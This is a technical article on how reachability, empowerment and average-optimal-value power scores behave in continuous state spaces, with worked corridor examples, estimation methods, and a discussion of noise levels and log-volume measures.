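# Measuring power in continuous state spaces: grid resolution, noise and the choice of measure

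## Power scores on finite states, and what is missing on a continuum

A power score measures how much an agent can bring about from a given state. Researchers in robotics, reinforcement learning and AI safety use them to give a robot a sensible drive when it has no task, to penalise actions that close off options, and to make precise the claim that capable agents tend to acquire power. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared.

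Three kinds of power score recur in the literature. The first counts the states the agent can reach. The second, empowerment, measures in bits how much information the agent's actions carry about the future. The third averages how well the agent could pursue many different goals. When the number of possible states is finite, each score is a count, a sum or an average. Positions, speeds and temperatures vary continuously, and for them the same formulas give infinity, or the same value for every state, unless something more is specified, and researchers disagree about what that should be.

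### States, actions and rewards

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as the cell of a grid that a robot occupies. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A transition is a move from one state to the next, and the model specifies how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. Transitions are deterministic when each action has exactly one outcome. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

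A reward function represents a goal by assigning each state a number, with higher numbers for states that serve the goal better. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less and an endless sum of them stays finite. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. The attainable utility of a state, for a given reward function, is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from that state.

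### Three scores in a corridor of five cells

As an example, suppose an agent moves along a five-metre corridor divided into one-metre cells, numbered 1 to 5. The agent can step left, step right or stay, and a step into an end wall leaves it in place. Transitions are deterministic. We compare cell 1, against the wall, with cell 3, in the middle.

The reachable set contains the states that the agent can reach within a given time. In one step, the agent can reach two cells from cell 1 (1 and 2) and three from cell 3 (2, 3 and 4). In two steps, the counts are 3 and 5. In four steps, both are 5, so the score no longer distinguishes the cells. The logarithm of the count is often more convenient because it turns products into sums. For example, two independent switches with three and five positions have fifteen joint settings, and log 15 = log 3 + log 5. In base 2, the one-step scores are 1 bit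 for cell 1 and 1.58 bits for cell 3.

A graded version of the count gives more credit for states the agent can reach quickly. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted to discourage robots from doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They define the reachability of a state y as the attainable utility for a reward of 1 on arriving at y. They then average the loss of reachability over all states, giving each state weight 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states.

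Empowerment replaces the count with a quantity from communication theory. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, say it quantifies "the options available and visible to the organism". They treat the agent's actions as the input to a channel and its later sensor reading as the output. In the corridor, the sensor reading is the agent's cell.

The definition rests on entropy. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the entropy of a random outcome S with probabilities p(s) as

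H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

Entropy measures the uncertainty about S before anyone observes it. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and with n possible outcomes it peaks at log₂ n, when all n are equally likely. The conditional entropy H(S|A) is the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, once the action A is known. The difference between the two is the mutual information,

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A),

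the number of bits that the action carries about the outcome. Its size depends on how often the agent takes each action. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any probability distribution over actions can produce, and empowerment is the channel capacity from the agent's action sequences to the state or sensor reading that follows.

Cell 1 shows why the definition needs a maximum. If the agent chooses left, stay and right with equal probability, it ends up in cell 1 two-thirds of the time, and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. If it steps right half the time, both outcomes are equally likely and the mutual information rises to 1 bit, which is the capacity.

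One bit is also the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes, and empowerment equals this logarithm in every finite deterministic system. Salge and colleagues derive this result, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. When transitions are deterministic, the action determines the outcome, so H(S|A) = 0 and the mutual information is H(S). With n reachable outcomes, H(S) is at most log₂ n. The agent reaches this maximum by picking one action sequence for each outcome and using these sequences equally often, so empowerment is log₂ n. In a ten-by-ten maze that Salge and colleagues reproduce from the first experiments on empowerment, the five-step values range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. The agent can therefore reach 11 cells from the worst-placed cell and 46 from the best, although it has the same 3,125 action sequences in every cell.

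Noise can change empowerment without changing the count of reachable cells. Suppose the floor of cell 1 is slippery, so that staying and stepping right each produce the other's outcome one time in ten. The count is still 2, but empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53 because the outcome no longer reliably shows which action was chosen. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) therefore describes empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states. Its example is a simulated taxi with 500 states, where each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. The taxi's three-step empowerment ranges from 1.55 to 2.75 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or from about 5 to 16 effective successors.

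Empowerment depends on the agent's sensors as much as on noise. In another grid world that Salge and colleagues describe, the agent can push a box. An agent that can sense the box has more empowerment near it, while one that cannot has the same empowerment everywhere, even though both can do the same things to the box.

Average optimal value starts from goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines it as attainable utility averaged over a probability distribution of reward functions. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the corridor agent makes one move and then stays where it lands. Each cell's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. The starting cell contributes 1/2 on average. The agent settles in the best cell within reach, which contributes 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 times its reward. The expected maximum of k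 such random numbers is k/(k + 1). Cell 1 has two cells within reach and scores 1/2 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5, while cell 3 has three and scores 1/2 + 9 × 3/4 = 7.25. On the slippery floor, an agent starting in cell 1 lands in the worse of its two cells one time in ten, which lowers the score of cell 1 to 6.2.

| One-step score | Cell 1 | Cell 1, slippery | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | 2 | 2 | 3 |
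| Empowerment, in bits | 1 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Average optimal value | 6.5 | 6.2 | 7.25 |

All three scores are higher in the middle than at the wall, but they can disagree even when there are only a few states. Turner and colleagues compare two states that each have one neighbour. From the first, the agent can move to the neighbour and stay there, while from the second it can move to the neighbour but must come straight back. The count is 2 and empowerment is 1 bit for both states, but with γ = 0.9 the average optimal value is 6.5 for the first and 5.79 for the second.

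*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives a more extreme case. A human stands in a hub with N rooms around it and a board of m pixels, and each of the human's goals is to be in a particular room. If a second agent behaves in one way, the human can flip pixels for T steps but cannot enter any room. Empowerment, measured here over the whole trajectory and not just its end, is then T log₂(m + 1) bits. If the second agent behaves in another way, the rooms open, the pixels stop responding, and empowerment is log₂(NT + 1) bits. With 15 pixels, 10 rooms and 10 steps, empowerment is 40 bits when the human can reach no goal and 6.7 bits when the human can enter any room. Such disagreements arise even on finite states because the scores measure different things, so no choice of grid or noise level will reconcile them.

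The finite scores already contain a choice of weights, which is easy to overlook. The count adds 1 for every state, and the random rewards treat every cell alike. Turner and colleagues show how much this choice matters in their own framework. If the distribution puts all of the reward on a dead end, the dead end gets the highest power score.

### The same corridor with real-valued positions

Now let the position be a real number x between 0 and 5, in metres. In one move, the agent can travel any distance up to one metre in either direction, without noise, unless a wall stops it. From the middle, x = 2.5, the reachable set after one move is the interval from 1.5 to 3.5. From the wall at x = 0, it is the interval from 0 to 1.

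Counting no longer distinguishes the two, because each interval contains infinitely many points and the infinities are equal in size. The rule that sends x to 1.5 + 2x pairs every point of the shorter interval with exactly one point of the longer. Counting also gives a tie between any two states from which the agent can move at all. The average that Krakovna and colleagues use fails too, since a weight of 1/|S| is zero when |S| is infinite. Scores that rely on the time needed to hit a state also lose their meaning, because hitting one exact state is, as Ji and colleagues point out, an event of measure zero in a continuous space.

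On a continuum without noise, empowerment becomes infinite because the agent at the wall can write a message into the decimals of its move. A move of 0.2718281828 metres carries ten decimal digits, about 33 bits, to anyone who can read the position exactly, and the agent could just as well use a million digits. Shannon likewise observed that specifying a continuous quantity exactly takes infinitely many binary digits, so sending it exactly generally requires a channel of infinite capacity. Daubt and Redder (2026), who wanted a safety measure for mobile robots, conclude in *C-STEP* that ordinary empowerment is useless for deterministic continuous systems because it is infinite at every state.

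Restricting the agent to a finite set of actions keeps empowerment finite, since it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences. But in a noiseless continuous simulation, different sequences usually lead to positions that differ at least slightly. Jung and colleagues observe that every state then has the maximum empowerment, so the score cannot distinguish between states. Salge and colleagues call this value meaningless and add that a deterministic simulation with floating-point numbers has no natural noise level.

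Average optimal value also becomes the same at every position if each position still gets an independent random reward, as in the finite case. The expected best of k rewards is k/(k + 1), which tends to 1 as k grows, so the wall and the middle both score 1/2 + 9 = 9.5. Independent rewards also model goals poorly, because two positions very close together would have unrelated rewards. Smoother rewards require choosing how the reward at one point relates to the reward at its neighbours, and the finite case provides no basis for that choice.

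The obvious repair, weighting all states equally, has no single meaning on a continuum because the weights depend on the coordinate used. An even spread over x gives the first metre of the corridor one fifth of the weight. If the agent's instrument instead records y = x², which runs from 0 to 25 and identifies each position just as well, an even spread over y gives the same metre one twenty-fifth. This problem does not arise with a finite list of states, because each of five equally weighted cells keeps one fifth of the weight however the cells are relabelled.

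### Measure, density, metric and cells

A base measure, such as length, area or probability, assigns a size to each region of a continuous space. Under length in metres, the interval reachable from the middle has size 2 and the interval reachable from the wall has size 1. With a base measure, integrals can replace the sums used on the finite list. A density is the probability per unit of base measure near a point, so its value changes with the unit or the coordinate even when the probabilities do not.

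A metric defines the distance between any two states. Without one, phrases such as "small noise", "nearby states" and "smooth reward" have no meaning. A metric does not determine the base measure, though in everyday space people tend to define both using the same unit of length.

A partition divides the continuum into a finite list of cells, so all the earlier formulas apply again. Its resolution ε is the width of the cells. At ε = 0.1 metres, the agent can reach about 20 cells from the middle and 10 from the wall. A partition can also make equivalent positions look different. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves 0.2 at a time along a uniform line while the analyst rounds its position to whole numbers. The agent can reach two rounded positions from 1.5 but only one from 1.0, so it looks more empowered at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere.

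Shannon's entropy has a continuous counterpart, differential entropy, which replaces the probabilities with a density f and the sum with an integral:

h(X) = −∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx.

Within a region of volume v, the uniform distribution has the highest differential entropy, log₂ v. This resembles log₂ n, the maximum entropy for n possible outcomes, but it can be negative because a volume can be smaller than 1. A uniform distribution over half a metre has a differential entropy of log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit in metres and log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits in centimetres. Differential entropy therefore measures spread relative to a chosen unit and coordinate, as Shannon stressed, and is not even an approximate count of alternatives.

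Mutual information avoids this dependence because it is a difference, h(S) − h(S|A), and a change of coordinates shifts both terms equally. The same difference shows why the capacity is infinite. Following Salge and colleagues, let the action be a number between 0 and 1 and let the outcome copy it exactly. If actions are spread evenly, h(S) = log₂ 1 = 0. Each action leads to a single point, which has zero length, so h(S|A) = −∞ and the mutual information is 0 − (−∞) = ∞. If each outcome is instead blurred evenly over a thousandth of the range, h(S|A) is about −10 bits and the mutual information is about 10 bits. Each halving of the blur adds roughly one bit.

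### Four possible suppliers

The missing measure could come from the agent's own noise and sensors, from geometric volume, or from a probability distribution over purposes. Without one, we can only make comparisons that hold under every measure.

Empowerment researchers have traditionally addressed this problem by appealing to noise and limited sensors. If the agent's moves miss by a centimetre, or its sensors cannot separate positions a centimetre apart, it can choose between only a limited number of outcomes. Where a simulation has no noise, Jung and colleagues add a small amount of Gaussian noise and interpret it as the limited resolution of action or sensing. That interpretation is persuasive for a physical robot with a known sensor, but weaker when the analyst picks the noise level for convenience, because the score then depends partly on that choice. Computing empowerment is a separate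 obstacle. There is a known formula for channels with a linear response and Gaussian noise, but *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that no general algorithm exists for continuous variables.

Daubt and Redder instead score a state by its log-volume, the logarithm of the length, area or volume of the reachable set. In the corridor, with length in metres, this gives 1 bit for the middle and 0 bits for the wall. Measuring in centimetres changes the scores to 7.64 and 6.64 bits but keeps the one-bit gap. The final score doesn't include a noise level, but the method requires a reason to prefer length in x to length in y.

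One approach is to put a measure over the goals an agent might have. Turner and colleagues do this with their POWER score, a rescaled average of optimal value over those goals, but their definitions assume finitely many states. Such an average can also depend on a measure over states through the way the goals are drawn. For example, when Ji and colleagues relate empowerment to average reward on finite states, they give each state a random reward with variance 1/b(s), where b is a reference distribution over the states. The typical goal therefore already reflects an assumption about how much each state counts.

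On a continuum, an agent can have high empowerment that is almost useless for its purposes. Ji and colleagues prove that for any number K there is a continuous system in which an agent has K distinct skills whose outcomes all lie within an arbitrarily small ball. As K grows, empowerment grows without limit, while the benefit of choosing between the skills can be arbitrarily small for any reward that varies smoothly. For example, an agent that can place a grain of dust on any of a million distinguishable points inside a square millimetre has about 20 bits of empowerment, but for most purposes it doesn't matter which point it chooses.

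Adding nothing avoids an arbitrary choice but leaves many pairs of states unranked. From x = 0.5 the agent can reach everything between 0 and 1.5, which includes everything it can reach from the wall at x = 0, so every base measure scores x = 0.5 at least as high as x = 0. The ranking of the wall and the middle, however, depends on the measure. Length scores the middle higher, while a measure with all of its weight on the first half metre scores the wall higher.

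## The view that noise and sensors set the scale

The researchers who developed empowerment hold that a continuous space needs no outside measure, because the agent's own limitations provide one. Two outcomes count as different only if the agent can reliably bring about one instead of the other and can tell afterwards which one it got. A robot that misses its target by a centimetre therefore has only dozens of distinct options in the middle of the corridor, and counting them doesn't require a grid.

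Empowerment counts only effects the agent can sense, although an unseen effect is still an effect. Salge and colleagues defend this by arguing that an agent can reproduce an influence only if it perceives it. They compare empowerment with two properties from control engineering, controllability (whether inputs can move a system) and observability (whether measurements reveal its state). Engineers usually express each as a number of dimensions. Empowerment combines them in one graded quantity, so a direction adds more to the score the more controllable it is.

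What an agent senses before it acts also affects its empowerment. For example, two rooms might have the same pair of buttons, wired in opposite ways. An agent that knows which room it is in has one bit of empowerment. If it cannot tell the rooms apart and each is equally likely, it has none, because each button produces each result half the time. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that average empowerment is highest for an agent that knows the exact state and lowest for one that knows nothing about it.

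Noise can even improve the score. Some empowerment methods look further ahead by keeping only the few action sequences that contribute most and extending those. Without noise, two sequences that end side by side count as much as two that end far apart. A little noise makes neighbouring outcomes overlap, so the selection favours sequences whose outcomes are farther apart. Salge and colleagues describe noise as a kind of "distance measure" between actions, which a list of states alone does not provide.

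Unlimited precision makes the score infinite or flat, as the corridor showed, and unlimited strength does the same. An agent that can act with unlimited force can space its outcomes so widely that any fixed amount of noise has a negligible effect. Even a single noiseless direction makes the score infinite if the agent's actions affect it, because the agent can put all its effort there. The view therefore needs a limit on the strength of the agent's actions as well as on its precision.

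### Binning and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

The simplest way to compute empowerment in a continuous state space is to divide the outcomes into bins. The analyst tries each action sequence many times from the same state and counts how often the result falls into each bin to get a table of probabilities p(s|a). The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm then repeatedly adjusts how often the agent should use each action sequence to make the mutual information as large as possible.

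The algorithm usually starts with equal probabilities for all actions. Let q(s) be the resulting overall probability of outcome s. For each action a, the algorithm computes

d(a) = Σ p(s|a) ln [p(s|a) / q(s)],

which measures how far the outcomes of that action differ from the overall mixture. It then multiplies the probability of each action by e^d(a), rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1, and repeats. Actions with distinctive outcomes gain probability, and redundant ones lose it. The average of d(a) is the current estimate of empowerment, and the process stops when this estimate barely changes. No action should start with probability zero, since multiplication could never bring it back.

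Cell 1 of the corridor needs only one round. Left and stay both lead to cell 1, while right leads to cell 2. With equal probabilities, q is 2/3 for cell 1 and 1/3 for cell 2, so the multipliers are 1.5 for left, 1.5 for stay and 3 for right. After rescaling, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. This makes both outcomes equally likely and raises the estimate from 0.92 bits to the capacity of 1 bit. The correction can be much larger, as in Jung and colleagues' example with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same outcome. Equal probabilities yield about 0.05 nats there, while the maximum is 0.69 nats, or one bit.

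Binning requires no assumption about the shape of the noise, but the choice of bins affects the result. If the bins have equal width, most of the data may fall into a few of them. Bins with equal numbers of samples avoid this, but Salge and colleagues warn that the analyst must fix them once for all states, or the scores will not be comparable. If the bins are so fine that each holds only one or two samples, every action seems to have its own outcome, even in a noisy system. The estimate then reaches its maximum in every state because there is too little data.

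### Monte Carlo estimates with Gaussian outcomes

Jung and colleagues avoid bins by describing the result of each action sequence as a Gaussian distribution. They draw random samples from each Gaussian, 200 in their experiments. For each sample, they divide its density under its own Gaussian by its density under the mixture of all the Gaussians. The average logarithm of this ratio estimates d(a), and the Blahut–Arimoto updates proceed as before.

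How well two actions can be told apart depends on the distance between their clouds of outcomes relative to the spread of those clouds. If both clouds have the same standard deviation and their means lie half a standard deviation apart, the choice between the actions conveys only about 0.04 bits. At two standard deviations it conveys 0.49 bits, and at six almost the full bit. Because the information rises gradually with distance, the method avoids the artefacts of arbitrary bin edges.

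The computation grows quickly with the number of steps. With five possible actions and three steps, there are 125 action sequences, and each update involves 125² × 200, or about three million, terms for a single state. A fourth step multiplies this by 25. To look further ahead without adding steps, Jung and colleagues hold each action constant for several ticks of the simulation. The method also needs a finite list of actions, so a motor with continuously variable force must be limited to a few settings.

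A single Gaussian fits poorly when one action can lead to two separate results, such as a ball bouncing to either side of a post. Walls cause less trouble because, if the simulation stops the robot at the wall, several actions produce the same mean and the algorithm treats them as redundant.

When the agent has to learn how its environment works, Jung and colleagues use Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts a mean and a variance from past observations. The variance reflects the agent's ignorance as well as physical randomness, so the noise level depends partly on how much data the agent has collected. Salge and colleagues point out that a state will look less empowered merely because the agent knows little about it. Jung and colleagues compensate by raising the scores of uncertain states towards the maximum, which encourages the agent to explore them.

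### The linear Gaussian channel

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, found a much faster method. They approximate the system near its current state as

S = TA + Z,

where A lists the agent's actions over the chosen period, S is the resulting state, T is a matrix and Z is Gaussian noise. For this kind of channel, communication engineers have long had an exact solution.

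The calculation begins by linearizing the dynamics. Each entry of T measures how much a small change in one action, starting from no action, changes one component of the final state. Movement that would happen without the agent acting, such as a pendulum falling, is left out because it carries no information about what the agent did.

The analyst then divides each component of the outcomes by the standard deviation of its noise, so that the noise has variance 1 in every direction. A component with a noise of one centimetre, for example, is now measured in centimetres. If the noise in different components is correlated, the analyst first rotates the outcomes to directions in which the noise is independent. Neither step changes the mutual information, which does not depend on the coordinates.

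A singular value decomposition splits the rescaled matrix into independent channels. Each channel pairs a pattern of actions with a direction of movement in the state space, and its singular value σᵢ is how far the state moves per unit of action in that pattern. A pendulum has two state variables, angle and angular velocity, so it has at most two channels however many actions the agent takes.

The last ingredient is the action budget P, an upper limit on the average of the squared actions, summed over all steps. If channel i receives the share Pᵢ, its signal has variance σᵢ²Pᵢ against a noise variance of 1. Empowerment in bits is

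C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ²Pᵢ), with Σ Pᵢ ≤ P.

The best division of the budget follows a rule called water-filling: Pᵢ = ν − 1/σᵢ² when this is positive and zero otherwise, with ν chosen so that the shares add up to P. For example, if the singular values are 2 and 1, the stronger channel gets the whole budget until P reaches 0.75, when a small increase in power adds the same number of bits in either channel. With P = 2, the shares are 1.375 and 0.625, and the total is 1.70 bits.

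The original papers omit the square in this formula. Salge and colleagues printed σᵢPᵢ in 2012 and again in their introduction to empowerment the following year. In both texts σᵢ is a singular value of the matrix, so the signal reaching the output is σᵢ times the action, and its variance must contain σᵢ². The printed formula would be correct only if σᵢ stood for the square of the singular value.

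Suppose the robot in the corridor typically moves half a metre, so P = 0.25 m², and its noise has a standard deviation of one centimetre. In metres, the rescaled singular value is 100, and squaring it gives a score of ½ log₂(1 + 10,000 × 0.25) = 5.64 bits, or about 50 distinguishable outcomes. In centimetres, the singular value is 1 and P is 2,500 cm², which again gives 5.64 bits. Without the square, the score would be 2.35 bits in metres and 5.64 bits in centimetres, even though the robot is the same.

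The omission can also change which state ranks higher. For example, with a budget of 4, one state might have a single channel of strength 5 and another might have two channels of strength 2.

| Formula | One channel of strength 5 | Two channels of strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With σᵢ² | 3.33 bits | 3.17 bits |
| With σᵢ | 2.20 bits | 2.32 bits |

If the square is missing only from the printed formula, the published maps of empowerment are unaffected. But anyone who programs the formula as printed will get different scores and sometimes a different ranking.

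In the comparison by Salge and colleagues, the sampling methods took days to map a pendulum's empowerment over more than two steps, while the linear method took less than a second. But the linear method assumes that outcomes change linearly with actions.

Collisions break that assumption. In the corridor, a robot 30 centimetres from the wall will often hit it when moving half a metre. But T describes only the effect of very small moves, which the wall does not obstruct, so the robot scores 5.64 bits there, the same as in the middle. At the wall, T is not well defined, because a small step away from the wall moves the robot but a small step into it does not. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that collisions can make the error uncontrollably large, and suggest that using several linear approximations might help.

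They also estimate T by fitting a straight line to sampled moves, which partly fixes the problem. If half of the sampled moves at the wall have no effect, the best line has half the usual slope, and the score falls by about one bit. The fitted line is still inaccurate, because it describes a robot that can move both ways at half strength. Large actions cause similar errors in smooth systems, because the response to a strong push may depart from the line.

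Salge and colleagues say they chose the budget P, a limit on squared actions, because it makes the problem solvable, and that other limits would often be more realistic. A motor, for example, typically has a hard maximum. The corridor robot can move at most one metre at a time, but under the budget used here the optimal Gaussian distribution produces a longer move about one time in twenty. Salge and colleagues knew of no direct way to compute the capacity with hard limits on each action when there are several channels with correlated noise.

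The size of P can also decide which state has more empowerment. In the example above, the state with the single strong channel has more with a budget of 4, but with a budget of 10 the state with two weaker channels has more, at 4.39 bits to 3.99. Salge and colleagues also observed such reversals in the pendulum.

### How later work chooses the noise

Later researchers kept the Gaussian channel and extended it to systems for which nobody can write down T. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) train neural networks to find T, a method they call Latent-GCE. One network compresses observations, such as camera images, into a short list of numbers called a latent state. Another does the same for action sequences. A third produces a matrix G that predicts the later latent state from the compressed actions. Training minimises the error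 in reconstructing the original observations and actions, and the error in predicting the later latent state.

The method worked on a pendulum that the agent saw only as 64-by-64-pixel images. The scores were close to an analytical solution, and an agent that maximised them swung the pendulum up and balanced it. In a box with two tunnels, the scores were lower inside the tunnels and in the corners, so a matrix learned from actual moves can reflect walls that a derivative at zero would miss.

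The noise, however, no longer corresponds to any sensor. Zhao and colleagues assume Gaussian noise in the latent space, and their capacity formula, which also lacks the square, gives it variance 1. The noise's standard deviation is therefore one unit of whatever scale the network learns. Doubling all the latent states would double G and raise the score, but the reconstruction could stay just as good because the decoding network could undo the doubling. Smaller latent states reduce the prediction error, but for reasons unrelated to what the agent can distinguish.

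Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, connect the channel to the Lyapunov exponent, a standard measure in physics of how fast a tiny disturbance grows or shrinks. Their generalised empowerment lets the analyst choose how long the agent acts, how long it then waits, and which stretch of the future counts as the outcome. For a single action and a very distant outcome, the sensitivity matrix yields what they call control Lyapunov exponents, which describe the growth of only the disturbances the agent can cause. High empowerment thus marks places where a small push has large consequences. The analysis holds for weak actions and small noise, and its printed capacity formula again omits the square.

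Tiomkin and colleagues also distinguish process noise, which disturbs the system while it moves, from observation noise, which blurs the final reading. They consider observation noise essential for comparing states and say that it "effectively determines the resolution". Suppose, for example, that process noise enters in the same way as the agent's single action, with a hundredth of its variance. In a calm state both reach the output unchanged, while in a sensitive state the system amplifies both tenfold. The signal-to-noise ratio is 100 in either state, so both score 3.33 bits. If observation noise with the same variance as the unamplified action is added, the calm state scores 0.50 bits and the sensitive one 2.84. Process noise alone can therefore keep the score finite but leave it the same in both states.

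In Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, published in April, several agents share an environment. A sensor matrix C selects the parts of the future state that each agent cares about. With F as the sensitivity of the state to the actions, Σᵤ as the covariance of the actions and Σ_z as that of the noise, empowerment for a single agent is

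½ ln |C F Σᵤ Fᵀ Cᵀ + Σ_z| − ½ ln |Σ_z|,

maximised over Σᵤ within the budget. The bars denote a determinant, which gives the squared volume scale of a Gaussian cloud. F appears twice, so this version contains the squared singular values that the earlier formulas lack.

Each agent in this model treats the other agents' actions as interference, so part of the noise comes from the situation being modelled. The agents take turns redoing their water-filling until none can gain by changing its own plan. The modeller still adds the observation noise, which Shah and colleagues describe as a realistic noisy sensor that also keeps the capacity finite.

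The modeller also chooses C. In a simulated flock of 125 agents, Shah and colleagues let each agent sense only its own heading. Agents that maximised their empowerment formed two streams moving in opposite directions, but without this motive they aligned. In earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, agents that tried to keep many different visual scenes within reach formed cohesive, aligned flocks. The two models differ in more than their sensors, but Shah and colleagues conclude that the precise choice of sensor matters and expect other choices to produce other patterns.

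In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (October 2026), Chung, Shah and colleagues combined the Gaussian channel with predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps, carries out the first and then plans again. They compute the sensitivity along the planned actions instead of along a path with no action, so the same plan can be used to measure empowerment and to move the robot. They add a small amount of noise to the final state "to ensure finite channel capacity", without reference to a sensor.

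Their objective is the logarithm of the determinant for the whole outcome cloud, without the term that subtracts the noise. For fixed noise, leaving out that term does not affect which plan is best, but the result is no longer an amount of information. It depends on the unit of length, so the corridor would score −1.00 bits in metres and 5.64 in centimetres, and a score of zero would not mean that the agent has no influence.

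Chung and colleagues tested the controller on a hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After a fall, the hopper recovered without being instructed to and settled in a crouch, which scored higher than standing straight. Zhao and colleagues had expected maximum empowerment to keep a hopper standing, and their agent did hold its torso at about standing height. The comparison shows that the most empowered posture depends on more than the robot's body, but it does not isolate the cause, because the methods differ in their noise, in the point around which they linearize and in how they obtain the matrix.

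### Measured noise and chosen noise

An engineer can measure how much a physical agent's movements scatter and the resolution of its sensors. Bins that match the steps of a real digital sensor are not arbitrary, and Salge and colleagues note that binning may then be more accurate than a smooth approximation.

Even when the noise is measured, some choices remain. A robot that stands still and averages four independent readings halves its sensor noise, so the noise level depends on how much time it has. A better camera raises the score even though the robot cannot change its surroundings in any new way. That suits a measure of what the robot can use to guide its actions, but perhaps not a measure of what it can change. Salge and colleagues report that Klyubin and colleagues, who let simulated agents evolve sensors to maximise empowerment, applied a small penalty for each sensor to avoid degenerate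 solutions.

Most published experiments on continuous systems use simulators, where the modeller sets the noise. The noise levels differ widely, even for similar systems.

| Source | System | Variance of the added noise | Standard deviation as an angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Pendulum and acrobot (a two-link gymnast) | 0.01 | 6° |
| Jung and colleagues | Bicycle | 0.001 | 2° |
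| Salge and colleagues, 2012 | Pendulum | 1 | 57° |
| Tiomkin and colleagues | Pendulum | 1 | 57° |

None of these numbers comes from a measured sensor, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. They write that if the noise is too small compared with the distance between outcomes, every state scores close to the maximum, and if it is too large, the effects of different actions blur together. The right amount also depends on the time step and on how far ahead the agent looks. They knew of no way to set these values for a new task except trial and error.

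Salge and colleagues assume a variance of 1, which they say involves no loss of generality. That is true when the noise is known, because rescaling moves its size into the matrix T. In their pendulum example, however, T comes directly from the equations of motion in radians and seconds, so a variance of 1 means an error of one radian in the angle and one radian per second in the speed. Using the same variance for both also treats these errors as equally serious, and measuring time in minutes would change that balance.

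A modeller who fixes the noise at 1 and then varies the action budget P is still choosing the resolution. If the noise has the same standard deviation s in every direction, the score depends only on P/s². Raising P from 0.1 to 5, as Salge and colleagues did for the pendulum, therefore has the same effect on the capacity as making the noise about seven times smaller.

For a simulated agent, the scale is still arbitrary, but it is now a standard deviation or a budget instead of the width of a cell. Noise has some advantages over cells because it has no sharp edges, it can differ between directions, and a future measurement could settle its value. Defenders can also point out that the exact value may not matter for every purpose. Salge and colleagues found that all the methods they compared gave a weak pendulum low empowerment when it hung down and high empowerment when it stood upright. But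 the reversals at larger budgets show that such agreement is not guaranteed.

When noise is small compared with the agent's reach, halving it adds almost exactly one bit per channel in every state. With the fitted slopes, measured power at the wall therefore stays one bit below that in the middle of the corridor as the noise shrinks. Log-volume gives the same gap without a noise level.

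## The view that power is the volume of what can be reached

The one-bit gap between the wall and the middle of the corridor does not depend on the noise level, so one could leave out the noise and measure power as the volume of space the robot can reach. On this view, a robot in open space has more power than a robot hemmed in by walls because it can end up in more places, regardless of its sensors. The reachable set follows from the robot's dynamics and the layout of the obstacles, both of which an engineer can check. This measure also avoids having to make up a variance for a simulator that has no noise.

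### From channel capacity to log-volume

Daubt and Redder derive the volume score from empowerment by adding noise and then removing it. Let g(s, a) be the state that action a produces from state s. They add Gaussian noise W with the same standard deviation σ in every state, so the outcome is S = g(s, a) + W.

Once the action is known, only the noise remains uncertain. Its entropy is

h(S|A) = log₂(σ√(2πe)),

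where √(2πe) is about 4.13. Noise of one centimetre therefore has the same entropy as an even spread over 4.13 centimetres. Empowerment is the maximum of h(S) − h(S|A), and the second term is the same in every state, so it has no effect on which state scores highest or on the gap between two states.

Daubt and Redder drop this constant and define the empowerment of a deterministic agent as the largest possible entropy of g(s, A), the outcome without noise. Entropy is highest when outcomes are spread evenly over the reachable set, so the score is log₂ V, where V is the volume of that set.

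With noise of one centimetre, this reasoning gives log₂(200/4.13) = 5.60 bits for the middle of the corridor and 4.60 bits for the wall. The log-volumes in centimetres are 7.64 and 6.64 bits. Subtracting the noise term lowers both scores by 2.05 bits, so the gap stays at one bit.

The derivation holds only when the noise is small compared with the reachable set. Daubt and Redder write the capacity as an exact equation, but its first term is the entropy of the outcome without noise, when it should be the entropy of the noisy outcome. With one metre of noise, their equation gives a capacity of −1.05 bits in the middle of the corridor. Capacity is never negative, and the correct value is about 0.49 bits.

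The noise must also be equal in every state. If a rough floor doubled the noise near the wall, the gap in empowerment would grow to about two bits, while the gap in log-volume would still be one. Whether the noise is equal depends on the choice of coordinate, because an error of one centimetre everywhere in x is not a constant error in x². The derivation removes the size of the noise from the score but still assumes which errors count as equal.

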